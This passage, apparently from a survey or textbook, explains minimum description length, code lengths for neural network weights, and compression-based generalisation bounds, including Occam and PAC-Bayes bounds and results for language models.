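A code gives each possible message its own string of 0s and 1s, called its codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends. For example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 for the messages A, B, C and D form a prefix code, and the string 110010 can only be decoded as C, A, B.

Short codewords are a limited resource. Once A has the codeword 0, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of all strings. In general, a codeword of ℓ bits takes up a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the available strings. These fractions can't overlap, so they obey Kraft's inequality:

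$$\sum_x 2^{-\ell(x)}\le 1$$

In the example, the sum is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1. Conversely, any whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality are the lengths of some prefix code.

The numbers 2^(−ℓ(x)) therefore behave like probabilities, so every code for a model's weights implies a prior. Conversely, a prior P gives a code with lengths −log₂ P(x), rounded up. If messages follow P, no prefix code has an average length below the average of −log₂ P(x). Rounding adds less than one bit per message, and a sender who encodes the whole dataset as one message rounds only once, so the lengths can be left fractional.

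This makes the coding argument formally the same as the Bayesian one, with logarithms to base 2. But a designer who uses the coding argument only has to defend how efficient the code is for a given message, rather than a prior belief that could be wrong.

The sender must also choose a precision for continuous weights, because an exact real number would take infinitely many bits. If the sender rounds each weight to a grid with spacing s, a weight w with prior density p(w) takes about −log₂ p(w) − log₂ s bits. If the spacing is the same for every weight, the second term is constant, and a Gaussian prior again gives L2. Interpreting L2 as a code length therefore means assuming that all weights need the same precision.

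### A two-part message

In the simplest MDL code, the sender transmits the model first and then the data, encoded using the model. Suppose 100 coin tosses produce 60 heads. A fair-coin model has no parameters and uses one bit per toss. With a biased-coin model, the sender must first transmit the probability of heads. If the sender and receiver have agreed beforehand on eight possible values, the midpoints of eight equal intervals between 0 and 1, specifying one takes 3 bits. The closest value to 0.6 is 0.5625, with which each head takes 0.83 bits and each tail 1.19.

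| Data | Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 heads in 100 | Fair | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 heads in 100 | Biased | 3 | 97.5 | 100.5 |
| 600 heads in 1,000 | Fair | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 600 heads in 1,000 | Biased | 3 | 975.1 | 978.1 |

The fair coin gives a slightly shorter total description with 100 tosses but a clearly longer one with 1,000, although the share of heads is the same. Describing the parameter takes 3 bits in both cases, while the number of bits it saves on the data grows tenfold.

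### How many digits a parameter needs

With 1,000 tosses, a finer grid shortens the total description. Specifying one of 16 values takes one more bit than specifying one of eight, but the 16 include 0.59375, which shortens the encoded data by 4 bits and brings the total down to 975.1. With 32 values the total rises to 976.2. A standard 32-bit number would bring it to 1,003, longer than the fair coin's description, because the extra digits barely improve the fit.

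The best precision follows from how the misfit grows near its minimum. If the observed share of heads is p and rounding moves the parameter by δ, the data cost about nδ²/(2p(1 − p) ln 2) extra bits. For a grid with spacing s, δ² averages s²/12, so the total cost of stating the parameter is

$$\log_2\frac1s+\frac{n\,s^2}{24\,p(1-p)\ln 2}$$

This is smallest at s = √(12p(1 − p)/n), about 3.5 times the standard error of the estimate. Finer digits would mostly describe random variation in this sample. Since s shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the parameter needs ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant, or one more bit each time the amount of data quadruples.

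A model with d parameters therefore needs about (d/2) log₂ n bits, if the data determine every parameter. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is 7.8 bits per weight, much less than 32. But a network with a million weights would still need 7.8 million bits, while sending the labels without a model takes only 166,000 bits.

### What changes for neural networks

The assumption that the data determine every parameter fails for neural networks, because many changes to the weights leave the output the same. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers such models. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues used it in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) to construct a two-part code that gives a function a short codeword if many settings of the weights produce it.

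They measure the volume of weight settings whose predictions are within a tolerance ε of the right ones, and set the codeword's length to the logarithm of the ratio of the total volume to this volume. As ε shrinks, the volume falls roughly as ε^κ, where κ is the learning coefficient (usually written λ, which here already stands for a penalty's coefficient). With ε proportional to 1/n, describing the model takes κ log₂ n bits to leading order. In an ordinary model κ is d/2, which gives the earlier count, but it can be much smaller in a neural network.

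Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁w₂ and the right multiplier is zero. The model is correct whenever either weight is zero, so the acceptable settings form a cross instead of a small disc around one point. Here κ is ½, compared with 1 for an ordinary two-parameter model.

The (d/2) log₂ n count is the same for every set of weights in an architecture, so it can help choose between architectures, but adding it to the training objective doesn't favor one set of weights over another. A penalty based on κ could, because κ can differ between two solutions in the same network.

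Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection between κ and compression on language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights of training checkpoints to fewer and fewer levels, and recorded the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss to 0.5. Over a large range of checkpoints, this number rose linearly with their estimate of κ, with an R² of 0.98. However, their theory makes the *logarithm* of the number of levels linear in κ, so the result is better evidence for a close relationship than for the formula. They also caution that their estimates depend on the settings of the sampling method, and nobody knows the true κ of a large transformer. They used κ to measure trained networks and did not add it to a training objective.

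### Getting bits back

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993) proposed an earlier way to avoid encoding useless digits of the weights. Training produces a distribution q(w) over weights instead of a single setting, and this distribution is wider for weights whose exact values matter less.

The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a setting w from q, transmits w on a very fine grid with a code based on an agreed prior p, and then sends the data encoded with w. After decoding everything, the receiver can run the same training algorithm on the same data to obtain q, and work out which random bits selected w. Those bits could have been a second, unrelated message, so the sender subtracts their number from the total message length.

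Take one weight with a standard normal prior, and let q have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. On a grid with spacing 0.001, sending the weight costs 11.5 bits on average and the refund is 8.7, which leaves 2.8. A grid ten times finer raises both the cost and the refund by 3.3 bits, so the net cost doesn't change. It equals the KL divergence from q to the prior, and the whole message has length

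$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[-\log_2 p(D\mid w)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) points out that this is the objective of variational inference. The bits-back argument therefore lets us interpret the KL term in that objective as a description length, even if we don't believe the prior.

For a weight with mean μ and standard deviation s, and a Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ, the KL term in natural-log units is

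$$\frac{\mu^2}{2\tau^2}+\frac{s^2}{2\tau^2}-\ln\frac{s}{\tau}-\frac12$$

The first part is an L2 penalty on the mean. The rest is a penalty for specifying the weight precisely, which ordinary L2 leaves out because it treats s as fixed. A weight that hardly affects the output can have s close to τ and μ close to zero, which makes its penalty almost zero. The KL divergence doesn't change when p and q are both converted to another scale for the weights, so this penalty avoids the problem that moved the MAP estimate of the coin.

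### Coding without sending the weights

Prequential coding, which dates to 1984 work by Philip Dawid and Rissanen, transmits the labels without transmitting the weights. Sender and receiver both have the inputs, and they agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. The sender transmits the first block of labels with no model. Both sides train a network on that block, and the sender uses the network's predictions to encode the next block. They then retrain on both blocks and repeat the process until all the labels are sent. The receiver can then train the same final network on all the labels. The message length is the sum of the losses on each new block, measured before the network has trained on it.

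*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares the codes on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The lengths are in thousands of bits. When the weights are sent explicitly, the length excludes the data.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels with no model | 199 | 166 |
| Weights as 32-bit numbers | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
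| Weights after network compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational (bits-back) | 22.2 or 24.1 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

(The paper gives both figures for the variational code on MNIST.)

Sending the weights directly makes the message far too long, even after compression. The variational code shortens the message, but it favoured small networks with poor accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its best model classified under 70% of test images correctly, compared with 93% for the best prequential model. The prequential code was also about half as long as the variational code on CIFAR-10 and a fifth as long on MNIST, even though variational training directly minimises the variational code's length.

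Blier and Ollivier could not say why. The optimiser may have failed to find the best q, or the Gaussians they used, which treat every weight as independent, may have been too crude. The exact Bayesian code might also be long. They doubted that the prior was the cause, because Gaussian priors of several widths gave similar results. They also chose the prior and training settings that gave the shortest messages, but specifying those choices takes few bits compared with tens of thousands.

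The variational code did expose memorisation. When Blier and Ollivier replaced the MNIST labels with random ones, the message became as long as it would be without a model, and the KL term fell to zero. The same network could overfit random labels with ordinary training. No code could have done much better, since the chance that a given code saves more than about δ bits on random labels is at most 2^(−δ).

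A prequential message has no separate part for the model, but subtracting the final network's loss on the training data from the message's length leaves a natural measure of the information in the weights. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this remainder as the area between the loss curve and its final level. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved that under a certain condition the remainder is on average at least the description length of the trained weights. Their code for the weights is based on the distribution of weights that the training algorithm would produce if the labels varied. The condition, which can't be checked directly, is that the network fits its training labels well but the labels can't be almost fully recovered from its weights. In their experiments on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, three badly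 underfitted networks had a negative remainder, which can't be a code length.

The most efficient of these codes for large networks therefore contains no penalty on the weights. A designer can train with L2, L1 or no penalty inside a prequential code and keep whichever gives the shortest message. This is a useful test of a penalty, similar to validation on each new block, but it doesn't explain why the penalty should take the form it does.

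### A test on formal languages

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, put a code length directly into the objective and compared it with L1 and L2. They used six artificial languages for which they knew the exact probability of every next symbol:

- aⁿbⁿ has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's.
- aⁿbⁿcⁿ adds an equal number of c's.
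- Dyck-1 has correctly matched brackets of one type.
- Dyck-2 has correctly matched brackets of two types.
- Arithmetic has nested sums such as ((1+1)+1).
- Toy English has sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep", including relative clauses.

Each language had a "golden" recurrent network, which reads symbols in sequence and whose predictions match the true probabilities. The networks for Arithmetic and Toy English were built by hand, and three others came from earlier work. The MDL objective later kept the Dyck-1 network, as expected, because that network came from a search that minimised description length.

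The code used by Abudy and colleagues lists a network's units, activation functions and connections, and writes each weight as a signed fraction. A weight of 1/10 has a short codeword, while 0.02234 has a long one because it is written as 1117/50,000. L1 and L2 penalise 0.02234 less than 1/10 because it is smaller. Abudy and colleagues argue that a penalty on size lets a network store memorised data in the digits of small weights.

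The length of such a code jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm with 500 separate populations of 500 networks each. At each step it compared two random networks from a population, copied the better one with a random change, and discarded the worse one. Networks occasionally moved between populations. The search started with a golden network among random ones and ran for up to 25,000 generations or 48 hours on 252 processor cores.

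In the first experiment the algorithm could change both the architecture and the weights. The table gives the percentage by which each selected network's test loss exceeds the lowest possible. The runs with no penalty capped description length at three times that of the golden network.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
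| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Arithmetic | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

A score can fall slightly below zero because the test set is finite. The L1 and L2 networks overfitted in every language, fitting the training data better than the true probabilities did. The L2 network gave zero probability to a possible symbol in all six languages. The L1 network made this error in five languages, and the MDL network made it only in Toy English.

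The second experiment fixed the architecture and let only weights and biases change. MDL stayed within 0.8% of the optimum on every language. On Toy English, L1 was 12.7% above the optimum and L2 was 39.3% above it, but the methods hardly differed on the simplest languages. All of them were within 0.2% of the optimum on aⁿbⁿ, and L2 did as well as MDL on aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

A third experiment used gradient descent, starting from golden networks for the three simplest languages. Excess loss on Dyck-1 rose from 0.8% to 5.0% with L1, 4.4% with L2 and 1.0% with no penalty. On aⁿbⁿ it rose from 0.1% to at most 0.5%. Correct networks were therefore not at a minimum of these objectives, and both penalties moved the weights further away than training without a penalty did. But Abudy and colleagues tried only λ = 1, and a smaller coefficient should have raised the loss less.

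MDL didn't always preserve a perfect network either. In the first experiment, it replaced the 579-bit golden network for Dyck-2 with a 327-bit network that needed 9 more bits to encode the 500 training strings and had 2% excess test loss. The replacement was right under the objective because it shortened the whole message by 243 bits. The paper's statement that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations is therefore too strong, though MDL's approximations were much closer than those of L1 and L2 on the harder languages.

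The paper also describes this success as independent of the optimisation algorithm, but it tested MDL only with genetic search. Every experiment used a single random seed, and the longest golden network took 967 bits to encode. The results are good evidence that weight size is a poor measure of complexity when an exact rule generates the data. They don't establish that MDL would help a large network trained on text or images.

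### Counting the weights that remain

In *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, Barth and von Petersenn (2025) approximate description length with an L0 penalty to make it usable in larger networks. They argue that an efficient code for the weights requires a prior, but the receiver also needs a description of that prior, which requires another prior, and so on. The regress stops at a distribution that needs no further description, which they take to be uniform over a finite grid. Every non-zero weight then takes the same number of bits to encode, so the model's description length is proportional to the number of non-zero weights.

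The argument gives L0 a justification that L1 and L2 lack, and it provides a possible coefficient, the number of bits per weight. That number isn't constant, because the receiver must also know which weights are non-zero. Identifying them takes about 11.4 bits each if 1,000 out of a million weights are non-zero, but only about 4.7 if 100,000 are. Each additional non-zero weight therefore adds less to the true code length as the network gets denser, whereas it always adds the same amount to an L0 penalty with a fixed coefficient.

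The L0 penalty also depends on restricting weights to a fixed grid of values. Without a grid, a single weight with enough digits could store the entire dataset, and L0 would still count it as one weight. Abudy and colleagues were worried about information being hidden in this kind of way. The grid's range and spacing are also choices, so the justification ultimately rests on a convention.

Gradient descent can't minimise a count, so Barth and von Petersenn replace it with surrogates, one of which is the sum of 1 − e^(−β|w|) over the weights. Each term is close to zero for a tiny weight and close to one for a large weight, and β sets how sharply it rises. The description-length argument supports the count but gives no basis for choosing β or for how the surrogate behaves between its two extremes.

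### The code is still a choice

In the two-part example, the fair coin gave the shorter description, at 100 bits against 100.5 for the biased coin, because the agreed grid had eight values. Specifying a value from a grid of four takes only 2 bits, and that grid happens to include 0.625, which lowers the biased coin's total to 99.3 bits and makes it the shorter description of the same data. Someone who had already seen the 60 heads could go further and give the value 0.6 a one-bit codeword, for a total of 98.1 bits. Kraft's inequality allows this as long as all the other values share the remaining half of the strings.

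A short code chosen after the result is known proves nothing, since for any particular network some code describes it in one bit. The remedy is to include the choice of code in the description length. If the sender picks between the grid of four and the grid of eight after seeing the data, the message needs one more bit to identify the grid. This brings the biased coin's total to 100.3 bits, and the fair coin again gives the shorter description. The same test applies to description-length arguments for interpretability penalties, including those for sparse autoencoders and for VPD's frequency term.

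Defenders of MDL can appeal to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Any general-purpose programming language can run an interpreter for any other, so changing the language changes this length by at most the length of an interpreter, however large the dataset. This difference becomes negligible with unlimited data but may matter with real datasets. The result of the Dyck-2 search depended on 243 bits, and an interpreter can easily be longer. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so practical work uses restricted codes for networks, which don't guarantee this bound.

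Such choices can build a lot of knowledge into a code. The code Abudy and colleagues used favored simple fractions and also had different building blocks for different languages. For Dyck-2, these included a multiplication unit and a function that gives the remainder after division by 3, both taken from the golden networks. They gave the correct solution a short description, whereas a code limited to standard units would have had to build the same operations from many parts. L1 and L2 had the same building blocks, so the comparison was fair in this respect, but the absolute bit counts depend on them.

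### Refined MDL

Later versions of the theory remove part of this freedom by choosing the code through a worst-case criterion. In hindsight, the shortest encoding of the data D within a model uses the best-fitting weights and takes −log₂ max_w p(D | w) bits. No code can achieve this for every dataset, because the probabilities max_w p(D | w) add up to more than 1. Normalised maximum likelihood (NML), which Yuri Shtarkov introduced in 1987, divides them by their sum. The extra cost is then the same for every dataset:

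$$\mathrm{COMP}=\log_2\sum_{D'}\max_w p(D'\mid w)$$

Any other code has a larger excess on at least one dataset. COMP measures the model's complexity, since it grows with the number of different datasets the model can fit well.

NML allows the biased and fair coins to be compared without choosing a grid. COMP for the biased-coin model is 3.7 bits with 100 tosses and 5.3 with 1,000, which agrees with ½ log₂ n up to a constant. The total for 60 heads in 100 tosses is therefore 100.8 bits, so the fair coin gives a shorter description, at 100 bits. The result is the same whether the parameter is the probability of heads or the log-odds, because the sum in COMP involves only the distributions in the model.

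In this pure form, however, COMP is the same for all weights within one architecture. It can help choose the architecture, but it does not act as a penalty on the weights, so the best weights are those with the lowest misfit. If a network is large enough to fit every possible labelling perfectly, each of the 10^n ways to label n images in ten classes has a maximum probability of about 1. COMP is then about n log₂ 10, the number of bits needed to send the labels without a model. Plain NML therefore gives no compression, even if the network predicts new images well.

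For most models of unbounded data, the sum (or integral) is infinite, even for a normal distribution with unknown mean. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, describe the modern solution, which multiplies p(D | w) by a "luckiness function" v(w) before taking the maximum. This can be any non-negative function that makes COMP finite. The best weights now minimise −log₂ p(D | w) − log₂ v(w), so the objective again includes a penalty, −log₂ v(w). When v is a probability density, these weights are the MAP estimate.

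Given a family of such functions, for instance Gaussians of different widths, a designer can in principle choose between them by comparing total message lengths, including COMP. This sets λ without validation data, but COMP is impractical to compute for a large network. The designer must still choose the shape of v by deciding which weights should get the short codewords, but no longer has to believe that the weights follow v.

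## Whether a short description predicts well

A code length measures how well a model summarises existing data. People who use a model mostly care about new data, and a shorter summary doesn't obviously predict new data better. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when performance on a sample carries over to new cases, links short descriptions to prediction with a counting argument. There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a large dataset by chance.

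### The Occam bound

Suppose a classifier h gets a fraction R(h) of all possible cases wrong, and a fraction R̂(h) of n training examples that come independently from the same source. If someone picked h before seeing the examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that h looks better than it is by more than ε:

$$P\big(R(h)-\hat R(h)>\varepsilon\big)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

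Training picks h after seeing the examples, though, and among enough candidates some will look good by luck. The remedy is to give each candidate its own margin. Fix a prefix code for classifiers in advance, let L(h) be the length of h's codeword in bits, and choose the margin so that h exceeds it with probability at most δ2^(−L(h)). By Kraft's inequality these probabilities add up to at most δ. Solving for the margin gives the Occam bound, which holds for every h at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

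$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The product L(h) ln 2 is the code length in nats, the natural-logarithm unit. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) states the same bound with a prior P(h) in place of 2^(−L(h)).

With a 10,000-bit description, a million training examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.06. A classifier with 3% training error then has a true error of at most 9%, with at least 95% probability over the choice of training sample. With a description of 100 million bits, the margin is 5.9, so the bound is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The margin falls below 1 only when the description uses less than about 2.9 bits per training example.

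Classifiers that make no training errors get a better guarantee. One with true error ε gets all n examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n, and dividing up δ as before gives

$$R(h)\le 1-\big(\delta\,2^{-L(h)}\big)^{1/n}$$

For 10,000 bits and a million examples this is 0.7%.

A designer could minimise the right-hand side of the first bound, treating it as training error plus a penalty. The bound sets the penalty's strength, but the penalty grows with the square root of the code length, so no single λ per bit reproduces it. At 10,000 bits, one more bit is worth adding if it removes about three errors on the million training examples, while at a million bits it only has to remove about 0.3. The second bound grows almost linearly with code length while the bound is small. Both bounds are valid, so the penalty's form depends partly on which inequality the proof uses.

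### Networks that can memorise anything

A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits to store, far too many for the bound to be informative when training on 50,000 images. Older theory used the capacity of a whole class of classifiers instead of the description length of one. A common measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples for which the class can fit every possible two-way labelling. If it is finite, a large enough sample makes training error a reliable guide to true error for every member of the class. On this view, penalties work by confining training to a part of the class with lower capacity.

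Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether this could explain the success of image classifiers. They trained standard networks once on the true labels and once on random labels, which have no pattern to learn. They also switched the usual regularisers (weight decay, dropout and data augmentation) on and off. The table gives percentage accuracies for a small Inception network with 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, and for the larger Inception V3 on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

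| Dataset | Labels | Regularisers | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | True | Augmentation, weight decay | 100 | 89.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | True | Weight decay | 100 | 86.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | True | None | 100 | 85.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | None | 100 | 9.78 |
| ImageNet | True | Augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18 | 77.84 |
| ImageNet | True | Augmentation | 92.33 | 72.95 |
| ImageNet | True | None | 99.53 | 59.80 |
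| ImageNet | Random | Dropout, weight decay | 91.18 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet | Random | None | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The networks memorised random labels almost completely under the same training settings used for the true labels. Any guarantee based only on what the network can represent must also hold for the random labels, where the gap between training and test accuracy is 90 points on CIFAR-10. Such a guarantee is therefore too loose to be useful for the true labels.

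Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation "is neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the gap between training and test error. It wasn't necessary because the networks predicted well without it, although removing it on ImageNet lowered test accuracy by 18 points. Data augmentation alone recovered 13 of those points, and augmentation adds information about images instead of penalising weights. On CIFAR-10, weight decay changed test accuracy by 0.3 points. Regularisation wasn't sufficient because Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random labels with dropout and weight decay on. This second finding applies only to penalties at their usual strengths, since a large enough λ would stop any network from memorising. One of the CIFAR-10 networks, AlexNet, failed to fit random labels with weight decay on.

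### Preferences that no one wrote into the objective

If the penalty doesn't select a good solution from the many perfect fits, something else in the training must, an effect called implicit regularisation. In a linear model, each step of stochastic gradient descent, which uses one or a few examples at a time, adds multiples of those examples' inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they therefore always remain a combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits the data perfectly, and it has the smallest sum of squares of any perfect fit. In the example of two identical thermometers, every step changes both weights equally, so training ends at (1, 1), which is also the limit of the L2 solution as λ goes to zero.

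Even there, a small norm doesn't explain good predictions. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear method of this type to the MNIST digits and got a test error of 1.2%, with weights of norm about 220. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. As with the change of units in the thermometer example, the norm is meaningful only for a given choice of inputs.

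The preference does not have to come from the optimiser either. Wilson cites experiments in which gradient descent on the full dataset did nearly as well as the stochastic version. In others, researchers drew weights at random until a draw fit the training data, and the resulting networks were competitive with trained ones at prediction. Wilson's explanation is that in a large network, the settings that fit and predict well fill far more of the weight space than those that fit well but predict badly. Much of that volume lies in flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the fit.

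### Compressibility as an answer

Wilson argues that explaining the random-label results requires no new theory of generalisation. His example is a degree-150 polynomial with a penalty on its squared coefficients that grows with the power of x. The polynomial can fit pure noise, but if the data lie near a simple curve, it fits them mainly with the low powers. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference among solutions that rules none of them out.

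The Occam bound is compatible with such a model because it depends on the description length of the chosen classifier, not on how many others the network could have represented. It also separates the true labels from the random ones. A code fixed in advance almost never shortens random labels by much, so a classifier that reproduces them all for CIFAR-10 needs about 166,000 bits. At that length, the bound for classifiers without training errors is 90%, the error rate of guessing. A network trained on true labels can get a far better guarantee if it has a short description.

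Finding that description is the hard part. One route is PAC-Bayes, a family of bounds that David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It replaces the single set of weights with a distribution Q over weights, and the code with a prior P fixed before the data. A common version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q at once,

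$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[R(w)]\le \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\hat R(w)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The KL divergence is the net length of a bits-back message, so digits of the weights that make no difference don't increase the bound. Wilson reports that in 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound (one better than a trivial guarantee) for networks trained on MNIST, but only a vacuous one when the labels were noisy.

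The other route is to compress a trained network, measure its training error after compression, and use the compressed file's size in the Occam bound. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and others that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of weights has a CIFAR-10 test error of at most 16.6%. Under the formulas above, this guarantee would require a description of at most about 13,000 bits, even if the network made no training errors. So this network, at least, learned something much simpler than its weight count suggests.

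### Bounds for language models

Language models add two difficulties, because their loss has no upper limit (a model can give the next word a probability close to zero) and the words in a document aren't independent examples. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2023) capped the loss by smoothing the predictions, and gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, including models with nearly a billion parameters. But it counted each document as one example, which left so few examples that the models had to be compressed until they wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2024) instead counted each token (a word or piece of a word), using the theory of martingales, which allows for dependence. It obtained non-vacuous bounds with milder compression, for models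 as large as LLaMA2-70B.

By 2025, the best bounds for models trained with the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter came from rounding each weight to 4 bits. The size of the resulting file grows with the number of weights, whether or not they store anything useful. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by encoding the training process. A teacher network trains on real data, and a student network trains only on text it generated itself. At each step, the student generates many candidate batches from a random seed that the sender and receiver share. The sender uses the teacher's probabilities to pick one, so that the picked batch follows the teacher's distribution, and transmits only its position in the list. This takes about KL(teacher ‖ student) bits, which is close to zero once the two networks assign similar probabilities. The receiver regenerates the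 chosen batches and repeats the student's training.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the student's description takes about 1 bit per parameter. The bound depends on C, the code length in nats divided by the number of real training tokens:

$$R\le\hat R+C\ln V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt C$$

V is the number of different tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and leaving out the part that depends on Σ, the guaranteed gap is about 0.6 nats per token at 1 bit per parameter (C = 0.035) and 2.0 at 4 bits (C = 0.14). Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats per token. Qiu and colleagues found that their bound was tighter than the one from 4-bit rounding, even when they assumed that rounding loses no accuracy. Their bound also tightened as models grew, because larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens,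 the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, as one would expect from memorisation.

These guarantees cover only the student, not the teacher or an ordinarily trained model. Qiu and colleagues also calculated the message's length without producing the message, because producing it would take impractically long. The result still matters for penalties because the networks came out compressible even though the training objective had no term for code length.

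The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies prompts, the instructions to a language model, chosen by their score on a small set of examples. If a code treats all tokens alike, a 50-token prompt takes about 780 bits, and with 1,000 examples the margin in the Occam bound is 0.52. A code that used 4 bits per token for ordinary sentences would halve that margin. For fine-tuning, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) encodes only the change from the pretrained weights, which is valid because those weights were fixed before the new data arrived.

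### What the bound licenses

The Occam bound holds only if the code is fixed before the data are seen. Suppose a network memorises a million random two-way labels and is then assigned a one-bit codeword. The bound would put its error below 0.2%, when the true error is 50%. Choosing among several codes after seeing the data is allowed only if the description includes the choice, as in the coin example.

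The code must be fixed beforehand, but the bound holds however someone found the classifier. A designer can try twenty values of λ, or use no penalty at all, and apply the same code to the result. The argument therefore supports an L2 penalty only to the extent that the penalty leads to networks with short descriptions in that code. It doesn't determine λ or require the penalty used in training to match the code.

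The bound also doesn't show that simple hypotheses are true more often. It would hold equally well if we swapped the codewords of a smooth curve and a jagged one, so that the jagged curve had the shorter description. Few hypotheses have short codewords, whatever they are like, so it is less likely that one of them fits the data by luck.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, nevertheless finds a justification for penalties. He considers a class that is too rich for a single guarantee but is divided in advance into a sequence of subclasses with finite VC dimension. Structural risk minimisation then minimises training error plus a penalty that grows with the capacity of the subclass. It guarantees that training error will probably be close to true error, and that the result will probably be close to the best in the whole class, within a margin that depends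 on which subclass contains the best. Anyone who wants these guarantees has a reason to trade fit for simplicity, even if the truth is complex. Sterkenburg acknowledges that no theorem rules out getting them another way, possibly through cross-validation.

In this argument, simplicity is a property of the subclasses. If each hypothesis is its own subclass, all the capacities are equal and only the code lengths matter, so the argument reduces to the Occam bound. Sterkenburg denies that this version justifies a preference for simplicity, because the length of a description depends on the language used.

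In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) direct a similar objection at Wilson and others who explain the success of networks that fit their training data perfectly. Classical theory has a theorem that links the capacity of a model class to reliable prediction, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model. They argue that calling a small norm or a short program "simple" makes a substantive assumption look like an application of Occam's razor. They concede that compression bounds apply to individual models, but say these bounds are tight only if models that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior.

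Both sides accept the bound, and Wilson says that a badly chosen prior only makes it loose. If a network has a low training error and a short description in a code fixed beforehand, the bound is enough reason to expect good predictions. But the objection is right that no theorem explains why training on photographs or text should lead to such a network.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows that whether a short description predicts well depends on the data. In a two-class problem where every possible labeling of the inputs counts equally, half of the labelings that agree with the training data give a new input one label and half give it the other. Averaged over these labelings, every learning method gets half of the new cases wrong, whether it prefers the shortest description or the longest.

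The Occam bound is true in that world but useless. Classifiers with descriptions of at most 10,000 bits can perfectly fit at most one in 2^990,000 of the possible labelings of a million examples. For almost all the other labelings, every such classifier has a training error near 50%, so the bound correctly guarantees nothing better than that on new examples.

Micah Goldblum and his co-authors reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) that real problems are nothing like a uniform draw from all labelings. Almost all possible long sequences are incompressible, but real data very rarely are, and neural networks are biased toward the kind of structure that real data share. Wilson points out that this would explain why transformers have replaced specialised architectures for images, text and other data, and why even networks designed for images have non-vacuous generalization bounds on tabular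 data.

The claim that a short description predicts well is empirical. Non-vacuous bounds are good evidence for it, since a short description with a low training error is almost impossible on random labels. But the evidence covers only the datasets tried so far. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn suggest that part of the regularity in data may come from how people collect, classify and standardise it. If so, a preference for short descriptions may work less well on uncurated data than on curated benchmarks.

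## Smoothness and Fourier-frequency penalties

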